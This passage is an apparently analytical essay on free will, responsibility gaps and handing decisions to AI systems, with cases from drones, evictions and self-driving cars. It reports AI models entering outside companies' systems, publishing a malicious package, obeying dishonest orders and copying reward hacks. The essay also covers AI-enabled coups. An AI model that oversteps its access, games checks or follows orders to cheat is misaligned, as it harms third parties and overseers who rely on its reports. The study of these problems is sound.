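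The duty to repair is a harder problem for the sceptic. Kant also held that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. If determinism means that the officer could not have checked the road, perhaps she had no duty to check it. Similarly, an army that was always going to refuse compensation might have no duty to pay it. Losing obligations would be much more damaging than losing desert. The sceptic can answer that "can" requires only a general ability, which determinism leaves in place, or she can rely on claims about what is good and bad, since the farmer's death is bad whatever caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such judgements may be enough for moral practice. The farmer's family may disagree, because "it would be good if you paid" is a weaker claim than "you owe us".

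### If people do deserve blame

Many philosophers who are not sceptics also doubt that autonomous machines create a serious responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that Matthias and Sparrow were wrong to think that responsibility requires control over an action once it has begun. On this account, someone is responsible for a harm if she helped to cause it, decided for herself to do what led to it, and knew or should have known what might happen. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist can't steer at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew about the risk and drove anyway. An officer who launches an autonomous drone likewise knows that it may kill civilians. The chapter also argues that Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion to his, because most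 people would hold an officer responsible if he gave a child a gun and the child killed civilians.

The case of the driver is convincing partly because he seems to have taken an unreasonable risk. If his doctors had told him it was safe to drive, the case for punishing him would be weaker. Similarly, if drones kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, the officer may have been right to launch one, and it is hard to see what anyone would punish her for. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

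If this view is right, Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons mostly fails. But the view makes the officer's knowledge essential, so an army that wants somebody to be responsible must make sure she understands what the weapon might do before she launches it. This requirement is close to the tracing condition.

Others rely on military organisation. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for what a weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, in exchange for the prestige of the post. Signing obliges her to reply to the farmer's family and gives her a strong reason to find out beforehand what the drones can do, although it doesn't give her control over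 the drone in the valley.

According to Gogoshin, Daniel Tigard goes further and thinks that machines can themselves be responsible in ways that fit our existing practices, which are already varied and flexible. If he is right, this part of the case for human control is at its weakest, because the drone might take over some of the officer's responsibility.

Some of these disagreements are about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace them to a 1962 essay by P. F. Strawson, Galen's father. Philosophers had mostly assumed that certain abilities make a person responsible, and that only then is it right to resent what she does. Strawson suggested that practices such as resentment and gratitude come first and make people responsible. On this view, determinism does not threaten responsibility. The view also leaves less room for a responsibility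 gap, and Oimann and Tollon found no author who both accepts it and believes that the gap exists. But the view needs some way to identify mistaken practices. Small children would not become responsible if most people started to blame them. Similarly, public anger at the officer does not establish that she is responsible for the farmer's death.

Others, including Königs, accept that there may be a responsibility gap but don't think it is cause for great concern. In 2025 Huzeyfe Demirtas argued that the gap exists but is neither new nor a moral objection to AI. The Cambridge chapter's fallback position is that a gap wouldn't do much harm. Punishment is supposed to prevent further harm and affirm the victim's worth, but a programmer may be able to prevent further harm by fixing the software, and a funeral affirms a dead person's worth without punishing anybody.

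That is true, but the farmer's family can't learn from a funeral why a drone fired at him, and the programmer can't fix a fault that nobody has reported. On this view, blame is no reason for human control, but the need to detect and explain errors still is, as it was for the sceptic.

Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that this was bad luck and nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he was careful and could not stop. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

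Many people meet this condition when AI goes wrong. In one of his examples, Carol designs a car to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, its owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. A real case might also involve testers, regulators, safety consultants and executives.

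Nobody has the means to call all these people to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener's partial solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. The volunteer permits others to hold her answerable, so they don't treat her unjustly by singling her out. Blame may still be appropriate if an investigation later shows that somebody was at fault.

Since Kiener's condition requires neither fault nor basic desert, a free will sceptic can accept most of it, provided her scepticism leaves room for obligations. The condition also gives human control a more practical task than Sparrow did. The army has to decide before the drone takes off who will answer for what it does, rather than search for the one person who caused the farmer's death. If it doesn't decide in advance, the officer may say that she relied on the manufacturer, and the manufacturer that it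 relied on the army's maps, and both may be telling the truth. An officer who has agreed to answer for the drone will also need the authority to make the manufacturer explain why the drone mistook pipes for rockets, or she will have little to tell the family.

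## Could an AI system have the same control as a determined human?

Compatibilists reply to the argument from determinism that a person whose choices are determined can still have control because of how her decision process works. A defender of the argument can use this reply to make a better one. If control depends on how a process works, it should not matter whether the process runs on neurons or on computer chips.

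Suppose a housing manager decides which tenants to evict when they fall behind with the rent. She is going on leave and can pass her cases to a colleague or to an AI system. The new argument runs:

1. A determined human controls her choices if her decision process responds to reasons and is her own.
2. It makes no difference what the process is made of.
3. Some AI system's process meets the same conditions, or soon will.
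4. So that system has the same control over its choices as the human has.
5. So giving it the decision is no worse than giving it to a colleague.

The parity argument is that the manager's control is worth having and the machine has it too. A compatibilist who believes in guidance control already accepts step 1. She will also find step 2 hard to reject, because she has argued against libertarians that ordinary physical causes don't prevent control. She can still dispute step 3 or the move from step 4 to step 5.

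### Agents without free will

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends machine agency with conditions that don't mention minds or freedom. On this account, something is an agent if it is interactive (a stimulus can change its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

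A spam filter, for example, reacts to each message, deletes old ones overnight, and revises its rules when its owner rescues a message from the junk folder. At the owner's level of description, it is an agent. The engineer who wrote its learning procedure sees some numbers change while the procedure stays the same, so at her level it isn't adaptable. Floridi and Sanders also hold that such agents can be good or evil. If the threshold is that the filter must never delete genuine mail, it is good as long as it deletes none and evil if it deletes any.

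*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies from the engineer's point of view that an agent is not a moral agent if it can't modify its own table of rules, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. That seems right for a spam filter, but fixed rules can't be the whole reason. If determinism is true, a scientist with a complete description of the housing manager would also find rules that never change, namely the laws of nature. The better reason for holding the designer responsible is that she wrote the filter's rules.

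This sort of agency is too weak to support step 3. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separated being a moral agent from being responsible, so a machine can be an agent in their sense and still lack the control that makes the manager responsible for an eviction.

### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, sets a higher standard. A system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. An intentional agent acts on goals and on beliefs about the world. It has causal control if these goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. This means that the agent would not act as it does without the relevant goal or belief, and that with it, the agent would act the same way in similar circumstances. For example, List would not raise his arm in a committee meeting if he did not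 intend to vote yes, and he would also raise it in a slightly different meeting if he had that intention there.

These conditionals look like the ones Nozick used for tracking, but they test whether behaviour varies with the system's own aims rather than with the facts and the moral reasons. A machine that pursued a bad aim with perfect consistency would have causal control but fail the tracking condition.

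List tests whether a system meets the three conditions by asking whether they belong to the best explanation of its behaviour. He treats passing the test as evidence of free will, not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. A chess computer fails because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play equally well without mentioning choice, and a thermostat fails for a similar reason. But if a system is so complex that only goals and beliefs can explain what it does, List thinks we should draw the same conclusion about it as we do about people.

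Critics doubt that language models have beliefs, because training only rewards them for predicting text. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that an accurate picture of the world is useful for predicting text, so training may produce one as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units inside language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

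List's idea that options exist at the level of agents applies to software too, although alternative possibilities seem harder for a machine to have. A model's weights, the prompt and the starting number for its random draws together determine every word it produces. An agent-level description, which covers the model's beliefs and goals, leaves out the starting number. Suppose the model would refuse a given request with 970 out of 1,000 starting numbers and agree with the other 30. Then both responses are possible for the agent, although only one is possible for the machine once the number is set.

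The example also shows a weakness in this account of freedom. If the model had good reason to refuse, the 30 lapses do not make it any freer. Kokko (2025) makes this objection to List's theory in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*. If a free choice must be undetermined even at the psychological level, then a person who sees clearly that one option is better may still take the worse one for no reason. Kokko proposes keeping the options open but letting the agent's reasons determine the choice among them. If there is a single best option, a free agent takes it. On this version, a housing manager could be completely free even if anyone who knew all her reasons could perfectly predict her choices.

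### Do current agents qualify?

List doesn't say whether any existing system meets his conditions. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some already do. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two test cases: Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft using a large language model, and the Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela concluded that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand such agents and predict their behaviour, and that this applies broadly to agents built on language models.

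Voyager is a more useful case than the Spitenik because it exists. We can learn from the Spitenik only what we should say about such a drone if somebody built one as described. Voyager looks at what it is carrying and what is nearby, sets itself a task such as making an iron pickaxe, writes a short program to do it, and revises the program if it fails. It keeps the programs that work and builds on them later. The natural explanation of why it is digging is that it wants iron and believes there is some below. Trying to derive the digging from billions of weights would be hopeless.

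Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, as distinct from a "physical" kind. List rejects the label because it might suggest a lesser sort of freedom, and he thinks free will was never a property of physics. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) treats free will as a spectrum that includes artificial and biological systems.

One objection is that these systems act only when somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that humans start, supervise and manage what such machines do, so we should think in terms of human-robot collaborations rather than machines acting on their own. In reply, List argues that an agent can be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal. The objection is also weaker now, since the Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems worked for at least ten hours without a message from a human.

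A more serious difficulty for the parity argument is that free will in List's sense is much easier to have than guidance control. He thinks great apes plausibly have it, but nobody would trust them with decisions about evictions. He says responsibility also requires moral cognition, and Martela agrees that free will is not enough for responsibility. Guidance control already includes a similar requirement.

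| | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Intentional agency, alternatives and causal control | Guidance control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess computer with fixed rules | No | No | No |
| Great ape | Yes | Plausibly | No |
| Voyager | Yes, since it adds to its own skills | Yes, according to Martela | No sign of it |
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes, if compatibilists are right |

Voyager's entry in the last column reflects the limited demands of Minecraft. A later model might do better, and Kokko suggests what to look for. He treats reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree and thinks a full agent must be able to weigh many goals at once. Suppose an agent has to reach a flag in the middle of a field. It may have to walk round a wall or open a locked door, so a simple rule of movement won't be enough. If somebody is lying injured on the grass, a human will usually give up on reaching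 the flag. A program that raises its score in a game by moving back and forth on the spot, without ever trying to finish, has only one goal, so Kokko calls it a partial agent.

Kokko also speculates that an AI able to pursue its goals competently in every kind of situation would need to weigh things flexibly, and that this flexibility might make it easier to align with human interests. But an AI can weigh one route to the flag against another without caring about the injured person. The Claude models were resourceful about means and still gave too little weight to the strangers whose systems they entered. Kokko grants that a flexible AI could act against humans on purpose.

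### Does a machine decide anything?

Some philosophers deny that machines make choices that could be compared with human ones. In 2018 Michael Robillard argued that the debate over killer robots rests on an incoherent idea, that a weapon makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. He thinks the weapon is either a genuine agent, in which case we should hold it responsible, or something like a social institution in physical form, whose apparent decisions are those of its designers. Heller also holds that autonomous weapons only carry out human decisions.

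If this is right, the parity argument fails at step 3. The housing manager is then choosing between her colleague and the people who built and configured the system, whom she has probably never met.

A weapon that homes in on any radar matching a stored list can be described as executing somebody's decision. That description fits a learning system less well. No one at Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 should publish a malicious package, so it would be a stretch to say that the model was executing somebody's decision. The philosopher Linda Eggert warns that comparisons with institutions can lead us to underestimate how far a system's agency is its own. She adds that autonomy comes in degrees, so the same machine may do some things autonomously and others under human control.

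Robillard's view would also exclude many people if we took "executing somebody else's decision" broadly. A clerk who applies a benefits table and a soldier who follows rules of engagement both carry out what others decided, yet we still say that they decide the cases the rules leave open. Something can also decide without being responsible, as small children do.

### Engineered motives

In 2019 the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that even if a robot had every capacity a moral agent needs, it would not be responsible, because of its history. They relied on Mele's condition that nobody has bypassed a person's capacity to assess her own values, and held that engineers bypass this capacity in a robot when they give it its motives. The robot is then in the same position as Sally, whom brainwashers turned into a killer overnight.

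A new robot may not be like Sally, who had values of her own and could examine them before anyone interfered. When engineers train a model from random numbers, it has no earlier values or ability to examine them that they could bypass. That makes it closer to Ernie, whose zygote a goddess designed, and Mele's condition doesn't exclude Ernie. Parents also give a child her first values before she can assess them. The objection is stronger against retraining. If a model could already examine its aims, and its developer then replaced them by adjusting the weights, the comparison with Sally would be hard to avoid.

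Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that children grow up and can discard what their parents taught them, whereas a robot may never be able to discard what its engineers installed. But some humans can't do this either, such as a man raised in a closed cult who cannot seriously consider leaving it. Many of us would hesitate to blame him for following its rules, yet he might still be an excellent bus driver. A history condition bears on what someone deserves and whose values he is acting on. Failing it doesn't show that his decisions are bad or that they fail to respond to the facts.

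### Rules without understanding

Eggert's own objection concerns moral understanding. She thinks a responsible agent needs "moral receptiveness", the ability to perceive that something matters morally, to reason about conflicts between values even in situations it has never met, and to want to get the answer right. Eggert thinks it is right that a person torn between two duties finds the choice hard.

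Would it be enough for a machine to behave as if it understood its duties? John Searle imagined someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it well by following a rulebook. In Mahi Hardalupas's variation, the person uses a rulebook to give moral verdicts. Eggert thinks that even perfect verdicts would leave something out, because doing one's duty involves knowing that one is under a duty and acting for that reason.

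This objection would exclude some humans, and Eggert accepts that it does. We wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, so we already entrust grave moral decisions to only some people. Accepting this makes her position more consistent than one that would let every human and no machine make such decisions. She also limits the objection to certain decisions. People have a strong interest in moral understanding when a court sentences them, but none when a machine sorts their recycling. Evictions are surely closer to sentencing than to sorting recycling.

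Eggert had narrow AI in mind, meaning systems built for one task, but today's language models can discuss a moral dilemma that nobody has put to them before. The first two parts of receptiveness are therefore less clearly beyond a machine than they once were. But a written discussion is weak evidence of the third part. Mythos 5 could write that its target might be real and still attack it. Human hypocrites also act against what they say, and we learn not to rely on their words.

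*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reply to List, accepts his three conditions as necessary but says they establish only functional autonomy. It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which in turn requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment and guilt, and it says current AI systems lack both. Plenty of adults never revise their ultimate goals, though they may be able to. The link to consciousness is also open to dispute. List separates free will from consciousness because free will in his sense can be observed from outside and consciousness cannot, and he sees no contradiction in a system that chooses without feeling anything.

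Another objection is that neither blame nor punishment could affect a machine. Under Kokko's practical test, it makes sense to hold an agent responsible only if the agent can treat being held responsible as a reason. If the AI system keeps no memory from one case to the next, a tribunal that condemns one of its evictions can't make it more careful in later cases. We would excuse a person with severe amnesia from blame for the same reason, but we would also stop sending her cases. A system with a lasting record of its mistakes might pass the test. Until one does, tenants have to direct their complaints to the landlord and the developer, who can change the system.

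None of these objections shows that a machine could never have the control a determined human has. Together they make step 3 doubtful for current systems, mostly because talking fluently about moral reasons is much easier than reliably acting on them.

### A colleague is not under your control

Suppose a future system overcomes every objection. It weighs the tenant's illness against the landlord's losses, cares about getting the answer right and learns from criticism. It would then control its own decisions, as the manager's colleague controls hers. But the manager doesn't control her colleague's decisions, and she wouldn't control the system's either. She can't steer either of them the way Dennett's child steers her model aeroplane, because an agent with its own judgement may refuse.

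So the parity argument could succeed at step 4 and make the case for human control more pressing. Martela says that, as AI gains freedom, moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. That shift might benefit a landlord, because a tenant who has lost her home can't collect damages from a language model that owns nothing.

Eggert's account of "autonomised harming" describes what the manager does when she hands over her cases. A harm is autonomised when people choose to let an algorithm decide whether to inflict it and on whom. Moral philosophers usually distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Eggert suggests that autonomising may be a third way of acting, which could carry the moral weight of doing harm even though the outcome is partly something that happens rather than something a person does. On this view, the manager didn't evict the tenant herself, but she did more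 than allow the eviction.

Eggert also argues that the principles for humans may not carry over to machines that act in their place. A driver may usually protect her own life before a stranger's, but it is less clear that she may have her car programmed to do so, especially if the state must treat every citizen's life as equally valuable. Terror may excuse a soldier who shoots an innocent person, but a robot feels no terror, so its rules should be stricter than his. If Eggert is right, step 5 does not follow from step 4, because two choosers can have equal control over what they do without being entitled to do the same things.

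Eggert also notices a danger in the opposite direction. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If part of the wrong lies in what the push expresses about the person who does it, that part is missing when a robot pushes, and delegation would seem to turn a wrong act into a permissible one. To avoid this, Eggert suggests starting from the victim's rights, which are the same whoever pushes. Similarly, a tenant with a right to stay has that right whether a person or a program reads her file.

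### What the landlord would have to find out

When the manager leaves her cases with a colleague, she relies on more than the colleague's record. The colleague has lived among people, knows what losing a home is like, and would hesitate to evict a woman who had just gone into labour, even if no training course had covered it. The colleague can also lose her job. An AI system might deserve as much trust, but not because its choices and the colleague's both have causes, or even because both the system and the colleague have free will in List's sense.

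The landlord would need evidence about this kind of decision. Suppose the system makes no serious error in 300 test cases drawn at random from past files. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, because a system with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300. If the landlord handles 5,000 cases a year, that could mean 50 wrongful evictions. The past files may also contain no case like the woman in labour. Testers should therefore change one fact at a time, such as adding a disability or a missing benefit payment, and check that the decision changes only when it should. They should check the system's actions as well as its written reasons, and include cases with no sign that they are tests.

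If the system did much better than the colleague, that would count heavily in its favour. Eggert thinks the possibility of making amends has moral value of its own, but she denies that we should prefer more harm just so someone can make amends for it. The landlord might then accept a machine whose moral understanding was uncertain, provided tenants could appeal to someone with the power to overrule it.

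The landlord would also have to know who can change the system. The colleague who starts on Monday will be much the same person on Friday, but a developer can replace a model during the week without changing its name. The 300 test cases would then be evidence about a system that no longer handles the files.

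## What changes when a decision passes from a person to an AI system?

The landlord can't infer from determinism whether an AI system will evict the wrong tenants, because two choosers can decide the same case differently even if both decisions are determined. Step 4 of the argument from determinism, that replacing a human chooser with a machine loses nothing, is therefore partly an empirical claim. Researchers have compared how readily people and machines obey dishonest orders, how often their errors coincide and how safely they drive. Some of these comparisons favour the machines.

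### Orders to cheat

Many people pass up a chance to cheat undetected, partly because they don't want to think of themselves as cheats. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, suspected that machines make cheating easier. A person can give a machine a goal without explicitly telling it to lie, and the machine may be less likely than a human assistant to object.

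In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes earned the most. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers assigned each of them one way to instruct it: writing a rule for every number on the die, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost the same as the delegators in the first study.

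| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing example data | about 50% |
| By setting the dial | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write down a lie. But nobody in these two studies instructed a human assistant, so the table compares ways of giving instructions, not humans with machines. A manager who tells her staff to hit the sales target and spare her the details also avoids explicitly asking for a lie.

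The third study did include human assistants. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, they asked a language model to cheat about as often as they asked a person. Another 975 people received the instructions and earned money for following them. In this game and in a similar one about declaring income for tax, the human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models followed roughly 60% to 95%. The gap remained when the models received the instructions meant for humans and the humans received those meant for models.

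The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The stakes were also tiny. The results on safeguards may remain relevant for longer. In the dice game, three of the four models kept obeying most of the dishonest orders after a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. They mostly stopped only when the order ended with a line expressly prohibiting misreporting. An employer can't count on anyone to add that line to every dishonest order, and the person giving the order is the least likely to add it.

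Delegation to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that it made people behave more prosocially in a game in which a group must save enough between them to avert a shared loss. People also delegate selfish decisions to other people. The paper describes an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick one who would give little away.

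Köbis and colleagues add that human agents often refuse instructions to cheat. In their tax game, 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross, and the agents who refused to cheat gave up their own money by declaring it. An employer who replaces such people with a model that follows those instructions removes those refusals.

### Rulers who need people to obey

Refusals matter more when the person giving the orders runs an army. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that even dictators can't keep power without soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A leader who expects these people to refuse may never give the order. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person could seize power with almost no help from other people. This is a forecast about systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategic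 planning, weapons development and hacking.

Two failed coups offer some support for this. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, civil servants refused to carry out the new government's orders, workers went on strike and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the plotters gave up soon afterwards.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 50 officers, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If 50 copies of one model hold those posts and always respond alike, the chance is 90%. Real officers don't decide independently, because they take orders, watch one another and fear arrest. A plotter can also replace those who refuse. The chance for humans is therefore higher than 0.5%, but a plotter still has to win over many people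 with different loyalties.

Conversely, if a developer trains a model to reject unconstitutional orders and the training works, all 50 copies will reject them. The copies also have no families that somebody could threaten to make them give in. Human refusal is less dependable. Heller cites a Norwegian study in which 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they couldn't positively identify as combatants. Human refusal isn't always admirable, either. In 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than act against opponents of Home Rule in Ulster, which put pressure on an elected government.

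A model that refuses unlawful orders is a safeguard only as long as the person giving the orders can't have it retrained, so the designer has the decisive power. Whether or not 50 officers have free will, a president who wants a different answer from them must persuade, frighten or replace them one at a time, and some of them will disclose the attempt.

### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

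The officers have an advantage over the copies because they differ from one another, and those differences also affect their mistakes. Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 clerks who each decide one claim a day and get 1% of their claims wrong. If their errors are independent, the office makes 10 errors a day on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 3. More than 25 errors in one day would be extremely rare.

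If 1,000 copies of a model replace the clerks, and the copies are also wrong 1% of the time but always err together, the average is still 10 errors a day. But on 99 days out of 100 there are no errors, and on the remaining day all 1,000 claimants get the wrong decision. The standard deviation is about 99.

Most real cases lie between these two. If n deciders each err with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

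| Correlation between any two deciders' errors | Average errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.68 | 10 | 82 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a weak correlation makes a large difference when there are many deciders. Whether the correlation makes things worse depends on the harm. An appeals office that can handle 10 complaints a day will fail if it gets 1,000, and a bank can survive a few bad loans but not 1,000 at once. But people will notice 1,000 simultaneous errors and may be able to correct them all with one fix, whereas they may never discover 10 scattered ones.

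Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had small open models bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They convert these correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, slightly fewer than one copy alone.

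Buying from several developers helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data may be one reason.

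Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had chosen its interviewees at random, about 0.3% would have got none. This is the concern behind research on algorithmic monoculture, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than a variety of less consistent evaluators would.

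But to see what a handover changes, we should compare the AI system with the people it replaces rather than with drawing lots. Twenty human recruiters would also agree about many applicants, partly because some applicants really are unsuitable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about tests. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other. People also agree because they share textbooks, prejudices and bosses. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) expects human crowds to benefit more from pooling their opinions than crowds of models do, because their members have much more varied backgrounds and expertise. That seems likely, but a welfare office would still have to give its clerks and the model the same files to find out how much variety it was giving up.

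These correlations also come from models that answered the same questions. Copies that handle different claims will all fail on the same day only if they share a trigger, such as a redesigned form or a trick shared among fraudsters. A sensible tester would look for such triggers instead of sampling a thousand ordinary files.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

Models that can see each other's work may err together for another reason. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited any trick to pass the test and told agents to say so if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

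When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed the check. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

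Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Over three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

These agents had fixed weights, so nobody had retrained them to cheat. An employer who tests one copy on its own and finds it 93% honest could therefore badly misjudge a team of copies. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem within the same conversation, but a new agent given only the first agent's notes was barely affected.

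Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, all involved programming, and none included human participants. People copy bad behaviour too. In a 2008 Dutch experiment that Vaid cites, Kees Keizer and colleagues left flyers on parked bicycles, and 69% of cyclists dropped them on the ground when the wall had graffiti, compared with 33% when it was clean. So Vaid's results don't establish that agents are more suggestible than office workers. But a team of agents can go through several rounds of copying before a human supervisor has read the first submission.

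### Tired soldiers and driverless cars

Counting only the machines' failings makes step 4 look worse than it is. Heller complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. He surveys decades of psychological research to show how far real soldiers fall short.

Lack of sleep reduces performance on tests of memory and decision-making by about 25% a day. In one study, high anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20% to 40%. In another, anxious police officers shot almost one in five suspects who were trying to surrender. Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit civilians or needlessly damage their property. In simulated combat, stress impaired the thinking of elite troops more than drunkenness would have.

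Soldiers also tend to see what they expect. In Kabul in 2021, the American military was looking for a suicide bomber in a certain kind of car. It found such a car, disregarded signs that the people around it were civilians, and killed ten of them, including seven children. Training does little to correct such errors. In a study cited by Heller, experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees.

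This is good evidence against the assumption that human decisions are careful. It is weaker evidence for Heller's prediction that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, because the studies didn't test weapons on the same tasks as people. A machine doesn't get tired or angry, but it may make errors that no soldier would. The survey also doesn't cover what soldiers contribute besides accuracy, such as mercy.

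Human and AI drivers can be compared directly because they use the same streets. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes, or 82% fewer, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers.

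Waymo chose the method for that estimate, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, the fourth city.

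These figures justify the belief that letting Waymo drive prevents many injuries in the places where it operates. They don't apply to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a meaningful crash rate for the others. There is also too little data for a firm comparison of deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so at that rate even 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths.

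An average can also hide correlated failures. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions around the city and the company suspended its service there. Human drivers got through the same junctions, handling them in different ways. A stalled car injures nobody by itself, so the event hardly shows up in crash statistics, but it can delay an ambulance.

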